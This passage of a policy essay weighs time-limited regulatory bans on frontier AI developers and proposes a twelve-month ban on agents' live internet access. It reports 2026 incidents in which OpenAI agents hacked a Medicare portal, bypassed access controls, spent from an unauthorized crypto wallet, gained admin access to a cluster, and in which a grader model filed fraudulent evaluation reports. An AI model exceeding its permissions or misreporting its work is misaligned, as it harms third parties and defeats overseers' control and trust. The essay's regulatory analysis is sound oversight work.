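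A regulator could instead use a moving limit, barring the developer from releasing a model that hacks better than the best freely available one. Moonshot's own policy is close to this. The limit wouldn't become obsolete, but it would rise whenever a better hacking model became freely available, and eventually the developer could sell something more dangerous than what the original order was meant to stop. Someone would also have to keep testing rivals' models.

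The developer's losses are another reason to keep the term short. Suppose its agents earn $50 million a month in profit and a regulator bans them for six months. The developer loses $300 million during the ban. If a fifth of its customers never return, it loses another $240 million over the following two years. Meanwhile, at Epoch AI's rate, the cost of matching the withdrawn product falls by nearly three quarters. The developer can keep training during a deployment ban, so it can return with a newer model, but it misses six months of learning from customers. A five-year ban would cost $3 billion before counting lost customers, and might end the business.

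A ban on a frontier capability should therefore last months, rather than years like Rite Aid's. Even short interruptions matter to frontier AI companies. OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks after finding misaligned behavior in its models, according to a report quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter. OpenAI said its wider safety work after the Hugging Face attack caused significant cost and delay.

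### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models acted without authorization (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

One was a breach of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After trying and failing to get nonpublic data from a government health institute, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's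 program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

A ban on using the model for hacking would have been hard to apply here, because OpenAI was using the agent for ordinary research. A ban on selling the model would not have covered this case at all. A ban on the agent's permission to use a live connection would have had a better chance of working, because the agent needed that connection to reach the portal.

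The same is true of two other incidents from June. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether it should do this, but it went ahead.

OpenAI has since blocked its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation. This is close to a self-imposed permission ban with no end date.

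### A twelve-month ban in outline

Suppose a court or regulator finds that a developer knew its agents had attacked outside computers but failed to stop them or warn the victims. An order could use the following terms.

| Part of the order | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Who must obey | The developer, its subsidiaries and successors, and contractors running its models |
| What it prohibits | Letting AI agents connect to outside computers, directly or through another service, during training, testing or internal research |
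| What it allows | Stored copies of websites and software, simulated networks, and released products with their normal safeguards |
| Where it applies | Every data center the developer uses |
| How long it lasts | Twelve months |
| Records | Logs of each agent's actions, with its tools and permissions |
| Notice | A report to the regulator and any victim within 72 hours of discovering an escape |
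| Return | Live connections only with monitoring that outside testers have tried to evade |

The records follow the recommendations in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which lists activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools as useful to investigators.

The order has to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that led the attack on Hugging Face as a prototype "not intended for release," so a ban limited to sales would not have applied to it. Internal use can also be riskier than public use. In a test after the attack, OpenAI found that its production instructions and controls, which it hadn't applied in the evaluation, could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The effect of these controls is also a reason to leave customers' products out of the order, which makes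 the ban much less harmful to people who did nothing wrong.

Researchers would have to train web-browsing agents on saved pages, which are less realistic because they don't change or respond as live sites do. But they could still measure hacking skills on simulated networks like the one the American and British institutes used.

### What would the ban have prevented?

If OpenAI had been obeying this order in June, the Medicare agent would have worked from stored copies and could not have attacked a government server. The order would probably have prevented the hospital data and cryptocurrency incidents too. A milder rule that allowed approved websites might have failed, because someone researching Australian medical spending could easily have approved the Medicare portal.

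A ban on giving agents internet access would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to have it. A ban that also covered access "through another service" would have required OpenAI to disconnect Artifactory from the internet and load it with software packages in advance. That would have closed the route the agents used, though they might have found another. But it wouldn't have protected OpenAI's own network, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19.

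A network ban would probably not have helped with the most recent incident on the list. On October 6, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The problem was that the reports were false, regardless of the connection used to send them.

All this assumes the ban was in force before June, but a penalty comes after misconduct. The earliest incident OpenAI has published happened in January, and a regulator could have acted on it in time only if OpenAI had found and reported it promptly. A ban imposed in the fall of 2026 would have required little that OpenAI wasn't already doing, much as Rite Aid's ban covered cameras it had already switched off. The main value of OpenAI's ban would have been to keep the company from restoring live access early under pressure from competitors.

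### Would developers still report incidents?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI's email. If every report led to a ban, developers would have good reason not to look for breaches.

Suppose a ban would cost a developer $300 million and outsiders had a 5 percent chance of uncovering a hidden incident. If reporting always led to the ban, hiding the incident would be cheaper on average unless concealment carried an extra penalty of more than $5.7 billion. If a prompt report led only to $30 million in repairs, an extra penalty of just over $300 million would make reporting cheaper.

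The order should therefore punish concealment and inaction much more than the incident itself. American aviation has a similar rule. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA program within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

The 72-hour deadline would distinguish fairly well between OpenAI's two best-known incidents. On July 20 the company connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and by the next day it had notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role. In the Medicare case, its security team had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't email Services Australia until September 10, at least 29 days later. The agency then took a day and a half to notice the email. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about OpenAI's delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

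Inaction is harder to judge. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in July didn't realize what this meant. OpenAI could say it didn't understand the danger, and a regulator could reply that OpenAI's employees had seen enough to investigate. An order should specify whose knowledge counts, for example by measuring the company's delay from when any employee responsible for security or safety sees evidence of an escape.

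Developers also need to know what to report. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behavior. In September it published reports on six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also began introducing a process for employees to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A regulator that banned OpenAI over those voluntary reports would give OpenAI's competitors a reason to publish less.
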